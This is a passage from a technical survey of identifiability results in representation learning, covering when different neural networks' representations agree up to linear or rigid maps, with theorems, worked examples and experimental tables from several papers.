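A is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices. It is computed only from output vectors, so the same matrix works for every input, provided that the same D pairs are candidates for every input. This is true of a classifier's classes and a language model's vocabulary. Anyone with the output weights of two such models can therefore compute A without running either model.

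Many classifiers add a constant, or bias, to each score. The same steps then give f(x) = Af′(x) + c, and subtracting the mean of each representation removes the shift c.

Taking a likelihood ratio removes an unwanted term here, just as it removed the unknown mixing function in time-contrastive learning. The resulting equation relates the network to a second network instead of to the log densities of the data.

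Training leads to equal predictions only in an ideal case. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct target. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability of each target given the input, so any two models that reach the minimum make the same predictions. Real networks only get close to the minimum, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly equal predictions but very dissimilar representations.

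### The diversity condition

Step 4 needs D difference vectors that are linearly independent in each model. K classes give at most K − 1 independent differences, because once we know how each class differs from the first, we can get every other difference by subtraction. So there must be at least D + 1 classes.

Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and even its largest version has only 1,600 coordinates. Image classifiers often fail to meet it. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, which is enough for ViT-B/16, with 768 coordinates, but not for ResNet-50, with 2,048. Roeder and colleagues therefore call the application to supervised classifiers an "interesting curiosity" and concentrate on networks that learn representations from other tasks.

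Having enough classes doesn't guarantee that the differences between output vectors are independent, since the vectors could all lie in a plane. Roeder and colleagues consider this a mild concern, because randomly initialized output vectors have independent differences with probability 1. But nearly dependent differences also cause trouble. If two of them are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), a discrepancy of 0.01 in one log ratio changes the second coordinate of f(x) by 1. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other pairs of targets until the matrix of differences is better conditioned, which works only if such pairs exist.

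Only one of the two models has to meet the condition, as long as its representations f(x) also span all D dimensions. If L is invertible, then f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x) still holds. Because the vectors f(x) span D dimensions, the matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ must have full rank, so L′ must be invertible too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the condition in this form.

### An example with three classes

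Suppose two networks sort pictures of the white square into three classes. The first has the representation f = (p, s), where p is the square's position and s is its size. Its output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its scores are p, s and 0. The second network has the output vectors (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1).

Subtracting the third output vector from the other two gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If the predictions are equal, the log ratios must be too, so

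p = 2f′₁ and s = f′₁ + f′₂.

The second representation must be f′ = (p/2, s − p/2). For the picture with p = 2 and s = 1, this is (1, 0), and the second network's scores are 3, 2 and 1 instead of 2, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The two networks predict the same class for every picture, but they give different angles between the pictures' representations unless both sets of representations are first whitened on the same pictures.

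If the second class is removed and the second network's two output vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 0), only the equation p = 2f′₁ remains. Then f′₂ can be any function of the picture, such as s³ or a constant. The two networks would still make identical predictions, but their representations need not be related by a linear map.

The example also shows that the 2020 theorem needs a correction where Roeder and colleagues state that the output vectors g(y) agree up to a linear map as well. The third class has the vector (0, 0) in the first network and (1, 1) in the second, but a linear map always sends zero to zero. This mismatch is possible because adding the same vector to every g(y) doesn't change the predictions. Marconato and colleagues subtract the vector of one fixed token from all the others, and these differences do agree up to a linear map.

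### Measuring linear agreement

Trained networks satisfy f = Af′ only approximately. Roeder and colleagues measured how closely by applying canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced for paired views, to the two representations of the same inputs. The method finds a direction in each representation such that the two projections are as strongly correlated as possible. It then repeats this step, keeping each new pair of projections uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has D correlations. Their mean is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations and 0 if the representations are uncorrelated.

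The canonical correlations are the singular values of the covariance matrix between the whitened representations z and z′. If f = Af′, then z = Uz′ with U orthogonal, so the covariance matrix is U, and its singular values are all 1.

The measure can be too high when there are few inputs. For two independent Gaussian representations with D coordinates each and N inputs, the average squared correlation is about D/N, so 64 coordinates and 640 inputs give correlations of roughly 0.3 by chance. Trained networks also tend to vary mainly in a few directions, with mostly noise in the rest, and Roeder and colleagues warn that this noise can produce spuriously high correlations. For GPT-2 they therefore used SVCCA, a variant that first reduces each representation to its k directions of greatest variance.

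This reduction can make the measure too low, because A can change which directions have the greatest variance. In the three-class example, suppose position and size are uncorrelated and position varies very slightly more. The main direction is then p for f, but close to a multiple of s − 0.62p for f′. With k = 1 the measure would be about 0.53, even though an exact linear map relates the representations.

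### Three experiments

The first experiment was designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. The inputs were points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with 20 further coordinates of pure noise, and each point belonged to one of 18 classes according to its angle around the origin. The representation had two coordinates, so three classes would have been enough for the theorem. Roeder and colleagues first trained a network on these labels, then used its predictions as labels for two new networks of the same design, which could therefore fit them perfectly. The two networks started from different random initializations. Their mean canonical correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps, and after the best linear map the two representations had a nearly linear relationship.

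The second experiment used CPC on CIFAR-10 images. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the network had to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from other images in a batch of 256. The encoder had 64 output coordinates. Roeder and colleagues varied the amount of data and, separately, the width of the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units, training five pairs of networks at each setting. The mean correlation rose during training and ended higher with more data or wider networks. This would be expected if small networks and small datasets keep training from reaching the ideal minimum that the theorem describes.

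The third experiment compared the four published versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Roeder and colleagues ran all four on about 2,000 sentences and recorded the last hidden layer and three earlier layers. For each layer, they computed SVCCA with k = 16, 64, 256 and 768 for every pair of models and averaged over the pairs. The last layer was much more strongly correlated across models than the earlier layers, and they report that its mean correlation approached 1.

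This matches the theorem, which concerns only the last layer, but the experiment used models that fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The four models differ in width, from 768 to 1,600 coordinates, so no invertible matrix can relate their representations. They also make different predictions, since the larger models predict text better. The result is therefore evidence that linear agreement extends beyond the cases covered by the 2020 proof.

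### Models of different widths

Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models of any width and dropped the diversity condition. A model's predictions determine a table with one row for each text x and one column for each token y, where each entry is the log of the ratio of p(y | x) to the probability of one fixed token given x. In a model of this family, each entry is an inner product of f(x) with a difference of output vectors, so the table's rank can't exceed the model's width. Marconato and colleagues define this rank through projections and call it the effective complexity. Two models with the same predictions must have the same effective complexity, whatever their widths.

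They then prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the table. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For example, a model with the representation (p, s) and one with (p, s, sin p) can make identical predictions if the second model's output vectors all have the same third coordinate.

The result helps to explain why many language models share the same linear features. Suppose that a linear function wᵀf(x) of a text's representation equals the log ratio of "yes" to "no" that the model would give after the added question "Is the text written in English?" If a second model makes the same predictions and f = Af′, then

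wᵀf(x) = (Aᵀw)ᵀf′(x),

so the second model also has such a linear function, with Aᵀw in place of w. Hence either all models with these predictions have the property or none do. Without the diversity condition, this holds only if the property depends on the parts of the representation that affect predictions.

Parallel word differences are harder to explain. Researchers have found that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is proportional to that of the second pair across all contexts. The rest of the space is unconstrained and could hide the parallel differences, but plots of real models show them in the directions of greatest variance. They suggest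 that either the models satisfy the diversity condition or something in the training method or the architecture favors such solutions. Their theorem doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

They also point out that the ideal case, in which a model matches the true distribution exactly, may never occur for text, because a softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability and some sequences never occur in real text. The models must also share a vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens two vocabularies have in common.

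### From agreement to true factors

The theorem compares two networks, so by itself it is a result about statistical identifiability. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, give conditions under which a classifier also recovers the true factors up to a linear map. They assume that:

- the factors form a vector u of length 1 with D coordinates;
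- each class c has its own vector v_c of length 1, all classes are equally likely, and the differences between class vectors span all D dimensions;
- within class c, the factors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c, with density proportional to exp(κv_cᵀu);
- each image is a continuous function of its factors, and no two sets of factors give the same image.

The encoder must be continuous and have D coordinates, which means that someone has to know the number of factors. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of class c for an image with factors u is then

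p(c | u) = exp(κv_cᵀu) / Σ exp(κv_c′ᵀu).

This has the same form as the networks' predictions, with u in place of f(x) and κv_c in place of g(y). A classifier that minimizes the cross-entropy must match these probabilities, so we can treat the process that generated the data as the second model in the theorem. Dividing, taking logarithms and solving the equations as before shows that f(x) is an invertible linear map of u. The classes must satisfy the diversity condition, but they needn't mean anything to a person. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for training in which every image has its own label.

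They tested the theorem on artificial data with known factors, using 1,000 samples and five random starts per setting. They measured how much of the factors' variance a linear function of the learned representation could explain.

| Coordinates of u | Classes | κ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
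| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

All five settings satisfy the assumptions, so the low figures reflect limited data and imperfect training. When κ is 50, the samples cluster tightly around their class vectors, so many class probabilities are close to 0. The proof uses the logarithms of these probabilities, but the loss probably depends on them too little to determine the representation well.

Replacing the distribution within each class with a normal distribution left the figure at 99.6%, but a Laplace distribution lowered it to 85.4%. One likely reason is that the log ratio of two normal densities with the same spread is also linear in u, apart from a constant, while that of two Laplace densities is not. If so, the result depends mainly on this linearity rather than on the exact shape of the distribution.

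The evidence from images is harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network with 512 coordinates to recognize only the category of the object in several sets of simple images, then fitted linear functions to predict other factors, such as position. In dSprites, a set of drawn shapes, the predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 when they used the raw pixels. For vertical position in MPI 3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.44. But dSprites has only three shapes, which provide at most two independent differences, and a shape's position is unrelated to its category. The theorem therefore can't explain why position could be predicted so well. An untrained network might also have preserved position, but the test didn't include one for comparison.

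A test on ImageNet photographs did include untrained networks. Human annotators had marked properties such as unusual brightness, shape or texture, and Reizinger and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict these marks from the last layer of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The classifiers predicted most properties significantly better than chance, though some properties, including brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels. ResNet-50 did slightly better than ViT-B/16 even though its last layer has too many coordinates for 1,000 classes to satisfy the diversity condition, so evidently such properties can be linearly predictable without the theorem's conditions being met.

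## Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations (2025)

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies when two models give exactly the same probabilities, which never happens in real training. Nielsen, Marconato, Dittadi and Gresele prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' representations can be far from linearly related even if their predictions differ only slightly, when the difference is measured as it is in training.

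### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

For one input x, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model p to a model p′ is

Σ p(y | x) log(p(y | x)/p′(y | x)),

where the sum runs over all labels y. Nielsen and colleagues average it over the inputs. The average is 0 if the two models make the same predictions and positive otherwise. Each label contributes the difference between its two log probabilities, weighted by its probability under p.

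This is a natural measure to try first because the cross-entropy loss equals the divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's, plus a constant that does not depend on the model.

### Swapping two clusters

To illustrate the construction, suppose two classifiers sort pictures into cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each represents all pictures of a class by the same two-dimensional vector.

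| Class | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, the output vector of each class points in the same direction as its pictures and has length ρ. The second model therefore swaps the output vectors of ships and trucks and moves their pictures along with them. No linear map relates the two representations, because it would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) where they are. Only the identity does that, and it doesn't move the ships.

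The predictions are nevertheless close when ρ is large. For every picture, the correct class has the score ρ in both models and the other three classes have the scores 0, 0 and −ρ. The correct class therefore has probability 1/(1 + e^(−ρ))², which is 91% for ρ = 3 and 99.999% for ρ = 12. The models differ only in how they rank the wrong classes. For a picture of a ship, dog is e^ρ times as likely as cat in the first model, and cat is e^ρ times as likely as dog in the second. The divergence works out to

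ρ(e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1)²,

which falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.00007 at ρ = 12. The disagreement about cats and dogs grows in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities that weight it shrink exponentially. The representations stay the same throughout, so they get no closer to being linearly related.

The general proof holds in any dimension D ≥ 2 with at least D + 1 classes, and it allows the representations of a class's pictures to spread out around the class's output vector. When the cluster moves, each representation keeps its length and its angle to that vector. Lengthening the output vectors then brings the divergence below any chosen positive number.

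Nielsen and colleagues also show that not even a continuous map relates the representations in their construction. Two pictures on opposite sides of the border between two clusters can be arbitrarily close in the first model and far apart in the second. They note that if both encoders give different vectors to different pictures, at least one encoder must be discontinuous. The example above doesn't need a discontinuous encoder because there are gaps between its clusters.

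To check the result numerically, they spaced output vectors evenly around a circle, permuted them together with their clusters, and increased ρ.

| Length ρ of the output vectors | Divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude while the representations remained practically uncorrelated.

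### Near-perfect training loss

The same construction applies to the training loss. If each input in the data has only one correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to 0 even though no linear map relates their representations. In the example, both models have a loss of 2 log(1 + e^(−ρ)), which is about 0.00001 at ρ = 12.

This is consistent with the definition of identifiability, which compares only models at the minimum loss. No model in this family reaches a loss of 0 on such data, because a softmax never gives any label a probability of 1.

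Very small probabilities are common in practice. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confident a photograph shows a cat or a dog assigns almost no probability to "spaceship" or "chair", and a text often has only a few plausible next tokens.

### A distance that does bound the difference

The proof of the exact theorem requires D log ratios of probabilities, including ratios between unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that compares log probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities.

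Choose a reference label y₀. For each other label y, let ψ be the standard deviation over inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and let ψ′ be the same quantity for p′. The main part of the distance is the standard deviation over inputs of

log p(y | x)/ψ − log p′(y | x)/ψ′,

or of the same expression with y₀ in the two numerators, whichever is larger. The distance takes the worst case over all labels except one, which the analyst may leave out. It also includes similar terms with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, which control the output vectors, and two terms with a tiny weight that make the distance 0 only when the predictions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues call it the log-likelihood variance distance.

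They pair it with a measure of dissimilarity between representations. The measure uses the vector of log ratios to y₀ for D labels, which is an invertible linear map of f(x), as in the exact theorem. They rescale each log ratio to variance 1, compute the D × D covariance matrix between the two models' vectors, and subtract its average singular value from 1.

If the distance between two models is at most ε, this dissimilarity is at most 2Dε. The proof is short:

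1. Each rescaled log ratio is a difference of two terms, one for y and one for y₀. Each term differs between the models by a standard deviation of at most ε, so the ratios differ by at most 2ε.
2. Replace the second model's vector in the covariance matrix with the first model's own vector. Since every ratio has variance 1, no entry changes by more than 2ε.
3. The matrix has D² entries, so the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most 2Dε. By Weyl's inequality, a standard result on matrices, no singular value changes by more than that.
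4. The first model's covariance with itself has ones on its diagonal, so its singular values average 1. The average for the original matrix is therefore at least 1 − 2Dε.

The distance detects the swapped clusters because it gives a disagreement about two unlikely labels as much weight as one about two likely labels. Lengthening the output vectors doesn't hide the disagreement, since it multiplies the log ratios and their standard deviations by the same factor. In the numerical test, the distance was about 1.32 and the dissimilarity was above 0.999 for every ρ.

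But the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2D), because the dissimilarity can't exceed 1. That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates and 0.00065 for 768. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added increasing noise to one of two identical models with two coordinates, the distance rose to 0.25, where the bound reaches 1, but the dissimilarity never exceeded 0.1. They conjecture that a tighter bound exists and that a suitably diverse subset of the labels would be enough.

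### Retrained image classifiers

To see whether clusters change places in ordinary training, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They limited the representation to two coordinates, so ten classes easily satisfied the diversity condition. The classes formed clusters arranged around the origin. In all ten runs, automobiles were next to trucks and cats next to dogs. Airplanes were next to birds in five runs, but in four others frogs lay between them.

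Two of the runs, examined in detail, had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other.

This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply linear agreement. It is weaker evidence about nearly equal predictions, because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, far larger than in the lower rows of the table above. Their log-likelihood variance distance was about 1.55, too large for the bound to apply. Having only two coordinates probably also made rearrangements more likely, since a class on a circle has only two neighbours, while a class in a representation with more coordinates can be close to many others.

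### Wider networks agree more closely

A second experiment varied the width of the hidden layers. The inputs were 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, divided by angle into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. Each class was a slice of the plane and the slice opposite it. The networks had three fully connected layers of 16 to 256 units and a two-dimensional representation. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting and kept those with accuracy above 90%. With six classes, this left 16 networks at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest.

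Wider networks made more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and learned more similar representations. Both measures also varied less from pair to pair. Some pairs were close enough for the bound to be informative, and all of these pairs satisfied it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width or depth can systematically raise similarity scores, and that much of the apparent convergence between networks disappears after correcting for this. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, the compared representations had two coordinates at every width, so comparing more coordinates can't explain the result. But the task was simple, and they don't prove that width must have the effect they observed.

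### Matching a teacher's predictions

A follow-up by the same four researchers and Simon Buchholz, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces the log-likelihood variance distance with a simpler one. For each input, subtract the average score from all the scores. The logit distance d is the square root of the mean squared distance between the two models' score vectors. In the example with ships and trucks it is √2·ρ, so it grows as the divergence shrinks. The paper proves that the mean canonical correlation is at least

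1 − d²/(Dμ),

where μ is the D-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's scores.

The divergence does bound d if every label has a probability of at least τ in both models, because d² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens, so τ can't exceed 1/50,000 and this factor is at least 23 million. A guarantee for such a model would require an extremely small divergence.

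The paper tests the two measures with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". Some students minimized the divergence and others the squared logit distance. The table gives the mean canonical correlation between student and teacher, averaged over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | Coordinates | Students trained on the divergence | Students trained on the logit distance |
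|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | 2 | 0.580 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 50 | 0.515 | 0.763 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | 10 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

On the bird images, both kinds of students classified about as accurately as their teachers, at 92–93%. The teachers had also learned to represent an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. A linear classifier could predict this attribute with 92% accuracy from the teachers' representations, 72% from those of the students trained on logits, and 6% from those of the students trained on the divergence, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

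On the synthetic points and the bird images, the logit-trained students also ended up with a smaller divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the divergence is hard to minimize, rather than because it constrains the representation too little.

### What ICA cannot repair

Nelson and colleagues assume that two encoders are approximately linearly related before whitening and ICA. A low loss or a small divergence doesn't establish that relationship, and neither whitening nor ICA can create it.

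ICA can even appear to succeed. Suppose the four classes in the example are equally common. Whitening then only rescales each representation, and a 45-degree rotation gives two independent coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. Neither is Gaussian, so Comon's theorem applies and ICA finds these axes in both models. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles in both. The second separates cats and trucks from dogs and ships in the first model, but cats and ships from dogs and trucks in the second. The two versions of this coordinate have a correlation of 0, but an analyst who saw only one model would have no reason to doubt either axis.

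Trained networks often agree much better than this. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* notes that other studies have found linear similarity after training with the cross-entropy loss, and suggests that something else, such as the early phase of training, may contribute. Until someone identifies that cause, researchers need to measure the linear relationship for each pair of encoders before applying ICA. In the four-class example, canonical correlation analysis would reveal the problem, because the two correlations are 1 and 0.

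## Hidden layers agree up to a rotation when later layers nearly preserve distances (2026)

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers only a network's last layer, because only that layer enters the scores linearly. Earlier layers and the compressed representation inside an autoencoder affect the output through further nonlinear layers. Two networks could therefore give the same outputs even if their hidden layers differed by a complicated nonlinear map, as long as the later layers undid it. Nelson and colleagues limit these differences by assuming that the later layers nearly preserve distances, an assumption that comes from earlier work on recovering true factors.

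### Distance-preserving maps followed by ICA

Suppose D factors u generate an image x = g(u). The function g is a local isometry if every small change in the factors moves the image as far as it moves the factors. Equivalently, the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of g, satisfies JᵀJ = I at every point.

A local isometry can still be strongly nonlinear because an image has far more pixels than factors, just as a flat sheet of paper can be rolled up without stretching. Unrolling the paper always gives the same sheet, apart from its position, its orientation and which side is up. If two local isometries g and g̃ produce the same images, then g̃⁻¹∘g maps one factor space to the other and also preserves small distances. Both spaces have D dimensions, so this map has no extra dimension to bend into and must be a single rigid map, as Joseph Liouville first showed in the 19th century.

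In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built a method on this fact. They start with Hessian eigenmaps (David Donoho and Carrie Grimes, 2003), which runs principal component analysis on each image and its nearest neighbors, combines the results into one large matrix, and uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the images. If g is a local isometry and the factors have connected support, meaning that their possible values form one piece, then with unlimited data these coordinates are a linear map of the factors plus a shift. FastICA then recovers the factors if they are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian.

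Horan and colleagues tested the method on realistic pictures with known factors, which they made by varying two settings of StyleGAN2, a network that generates photographs. In one set, a cat's pose and fur color changed. The method recovered both factors in all eight sets of 3,000 images, while ordinary autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis. On the cat pictures, the mean correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. But 3,000 images is a very dense sample for two factors, and they warn that sampling noise can distort the results of such methods when the images are sparser.

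### When distances are only nearly preserved

No real process preserves distances exactly, and some identifiability results fail as soon as an assumption is slightly wrong. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of Gaussian factors and a piecewise linear mixing function. If the function is exactly piecewise linear, the data determine the factors up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous one-to-one function arbitrarily closely, including those that scramble the factors, so in practice it may be very hard to tell the right answer from a wrong one using the data.

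Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that the result for local isometries is more robust. They measure the departure from local isometry by Θ, which averages over the factor space how far the Jacobians of g and its inverse are from a rotation. They then use a theorem from the study of elastic materials, by which a map between spaces of equal dimension is close to a single rigid map if its derivative is close to some rotation at every point. The rotation can't vary much from place to place unless the map stretches the space somewhere.

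Of all the representations that could have produced the data, the one closest to a local isometry equals a rigid map of the true factors plus an average error of at most CΘ, where C doesn't depend on g. ICA can still approximately recover the factors despite an error of this kind. For data of the form x = As + ηh(s), with a small nonlinear part ηh(s), contrasts such as log cosh still have a local optimum at a distance of order η from each true axis, provided the factors meet the same condition that FastICA needs in the linear case. The mean correlation between true and recovered factors is then at least 1 minus a multiple of η². The loss scales with η² because tilting an axis by a small angle η lowers the correlation by only about η²/2.

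The guarantee applies to the most nearly isometric representation, which nobody has a reliable way to find. Buchholz and Schölkopf acknowledge that the search is non-convex and difficult in practice, and they give no numerical value for C.

### From equal outputs to similar hidden layers

Nelson and colleagues move the assumption from the process that generated the data to the network. Call the first layers the encoder f and the remaining layers the decoder g, so that the network's output is g(f(x)). The decoder is locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz if every point z has a neighborhood in which

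‖z − z′‖/(1+L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1+L)‖z − z′‖.

With L = 0 the decoder is a local isometry, and with L = 0.01 it changes small distances by about 1% at most. Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two networks that both minimize the loss, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two vectors in a representation. The proof of their Theorem 1 has five steps:

1. Both networks give the same outputs, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)).
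2. The decoder g′ never sends two vectors to the same output, so we can invert it: f′(x) = T(f(x)), with T = g′⁻¹∘g.
3. Both g and g′⁻¹ change small distances by a factor of at most 1+L, so T changes them by at most (1+L)². If the representations fill convex sets, the same limit holds for large distances, because we can divide the straight line between two points into short pieces.
4. No distance exceeds Δ, so T changes every distance by at most ((1+L)² − 1)Δ = (2L + L²)Δ.
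5. A map that changes distances by so little lies close to a rigid map.

The last step uses a theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, and it gives the result. For some rigid map U, the distance between f′(x) and U(f(x)) is at most

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

for almost every input, where c_D depends only on the number of coordinates D.

Nothing in this argument refers to true factors, so it is a result about statistical identifiability. (With a similar assumption about how the data arose, Nelson and colleagues extend it to the factors themselves.)

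### What the assumptions exclude

The first assumption is that training determines the output uniquely. This is reasonable for a network trained to minimize the mean squared error, because the best possible output is then the average of the target given the input, which is unique. The assumption doesn't require perfect reconstruction. But a masked autoencoder sees only partly hidden images during training, and its representation of whole images matters too. To cover whole images, Nelson and colleagues assume that the network is continuous and that masked images come arbitrarily close to every whole image. Such closeness is hard to reconcile with hiding a fixed share of each image.

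The decoder must also be smooth and injective, meaning it gives different outputs for different vectors. A smooth injective map can't reduce the number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply to a layer whose information the later layers compress or discard. A classifier that ignores an object's position isn't injective on any earlier layer that records that position. An ordinary ReLU can also fail to be injective, since it sends all negative numbers to zero.

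Without the convexity assumption, the theorem's conclusion can fail. Suppose one representation fills a strip of length π and width 0.02, and the other fills the same strip bent into a half-circle of radius 1. The bending changes small distances by at most about 1%, but it reduces the distance between the two ends from 3.14 to 2. No rigid map comes close to doing this. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the half-circle isn't convex.

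Separate clusters are a worse problem, because a map can move one cluster and leave another in place while preserving every small distance exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that their result also fails for factors with disconnected support. Nielsen and colleagues constructed classifiers whose clusters of pictures change places, which shows how a representation can have gaps between clusters.

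### How small the distortion has to be

Nelson and colleagues report that c₃ is about 18.8. For a representation with three coordinates and L = 0.01, the bound is therefore

18.8 × √0.0201 × Δ ≈ 2.7Δ,

or 2.7 times the diameter of the representation. Any set of diameter Δ in three dimensions fits in a ball of radius 0.61Δ, as Heinrich Jung proved in 1901. We can always shift two such balls so that their centers coincide, which leaves no pair of points more than 1.22Δ apart. A bound of 2.7Δ therefore gives no information. It falls below Δ only when L is less than about 0.0014, and below a tenth of Δ only when L is less than about 0.000014.

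The slow improvement comes from the square root. *A survey of nearisometries* (Väisälä, 2001) shows with a simple example why the general theorem needs it. If we bend a straight segment slightly at its midpoint so that its ends rise by h, the shape moves by about h, but distances change by only about h² because each half lengthens by an amount proportional to h². This is possible only because the segment is thin and has a second dimension to bend into. For sets that are thick in every direction, Väisälä gives bounds proportional to the change in distances. For a ball in D dimensions, the constant is 10D^(3/2), which is about 52 for D = 3.

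| L | Bound of Nelson and colleagues, D = 3 | Bound if the representation fills a ball, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7Δ | 1.04Δ |
| 0.001 | 0.84Δ | 0.10Δ |
| 0.0001 | 0.27Δ | 0.010Δ |
| 0.00001 | 0.084Δ | 0.0010Δ |

Even the better bound loosens quickly as the dimension grows. With 768 coordinates, its constant is about 213,000, so the bound is less than Δ only if L is below roughly 0.000002.

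Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. Väisälä describes a proof by Matoušková that, however small L is, in enough dimensions there is a (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz map that differs from every rigid map by at least 0.71 somewhere in the unit ball. The construction splits the space into planes and rotates the points in each plane by an angle that changes slowly with their distance from the origin. For L = 0.01 it needs more than 10^100 dimensions, so it doesn't show that errors this large occur in networks of ordinary width. Real encoders may agree far better than any of these bounds guarantee. So far, the theorem gives a reason to expect the error to shrink with L, but no useful estimate of its size.

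### The extension to language models

Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models. They treat the last hidden layer as the output, since Roeder and colleagues proved that equal predictions determine it up to a linear map. But step 1 of the theorem's proof requires equal outputs, and these outputs agree only up to an invertible matrix A, so that g(f(x)) = Ag′(f′(x)). The map between the hidden layers is then T = g′⁻¹∘A⁻¹∘g, and A can stretch distances by any amount.

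The conclusion that hidden layers agree up to a rotation can fail. Suppose one network has the hidden vector (p, s) and another has (2p, s), and the remaining layers before the scores leave these vectors unchanged, so both decoders have L = 0. If the second network's output vectors match the first's except that their first coordinate is halved, the two networks make the same predictions, but no rotation turns (p, s) into (2p, s).

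We can repair the argument in two ways. If A changes no distance by more than a factor of 1+a, the same proof works with (1+L)²(1+a) − 1 in place of 2L + L², which is only slightly larger when A is nearly orthogonal. Alternatively, we can take the output to be the scores minus their average for each input, which equal predictions determine exactly. The decoder then includes the output weights, so these must also nearly preserve distances, which the usual training loss doesn't require.

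Without either repair, the hidden layers still agree approximately up to a linear map if L is small enough. Buchholz and Schölkopf remark that the rigidity theorem applies directly to a map whose input and output have the same dimension. The layers of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, all have the same width. If the later layers nearly preserve distances on a convex set, they are therefore close to a rigid map, and the hidden layer is close to a rotated copy of the last one. Linear agreement between the last layers then carries over to the hidden layers, which is enough for whitening and ICA because they can start from a linear relation.

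By the same remark, the theorem gives a strong guarantee for such models only when L is so small that their later layers are almost linear. An autoencoder's decoder can be more nonlinear, because it maps a few coordinates to many pixels and can bend the representation without stretching it.

Text raises two further difficulties. First, a transformer's last-layer vector at one token depends on the hidden vectors at all earlier tokens, so an injective decoder has to take in and return the vectors at every position. Second, a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, so its representations form a finite set, which is never convex unless it is a single point. One can treat a dense cloud of points as approximately convex, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

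### An experiment with handwritten digits

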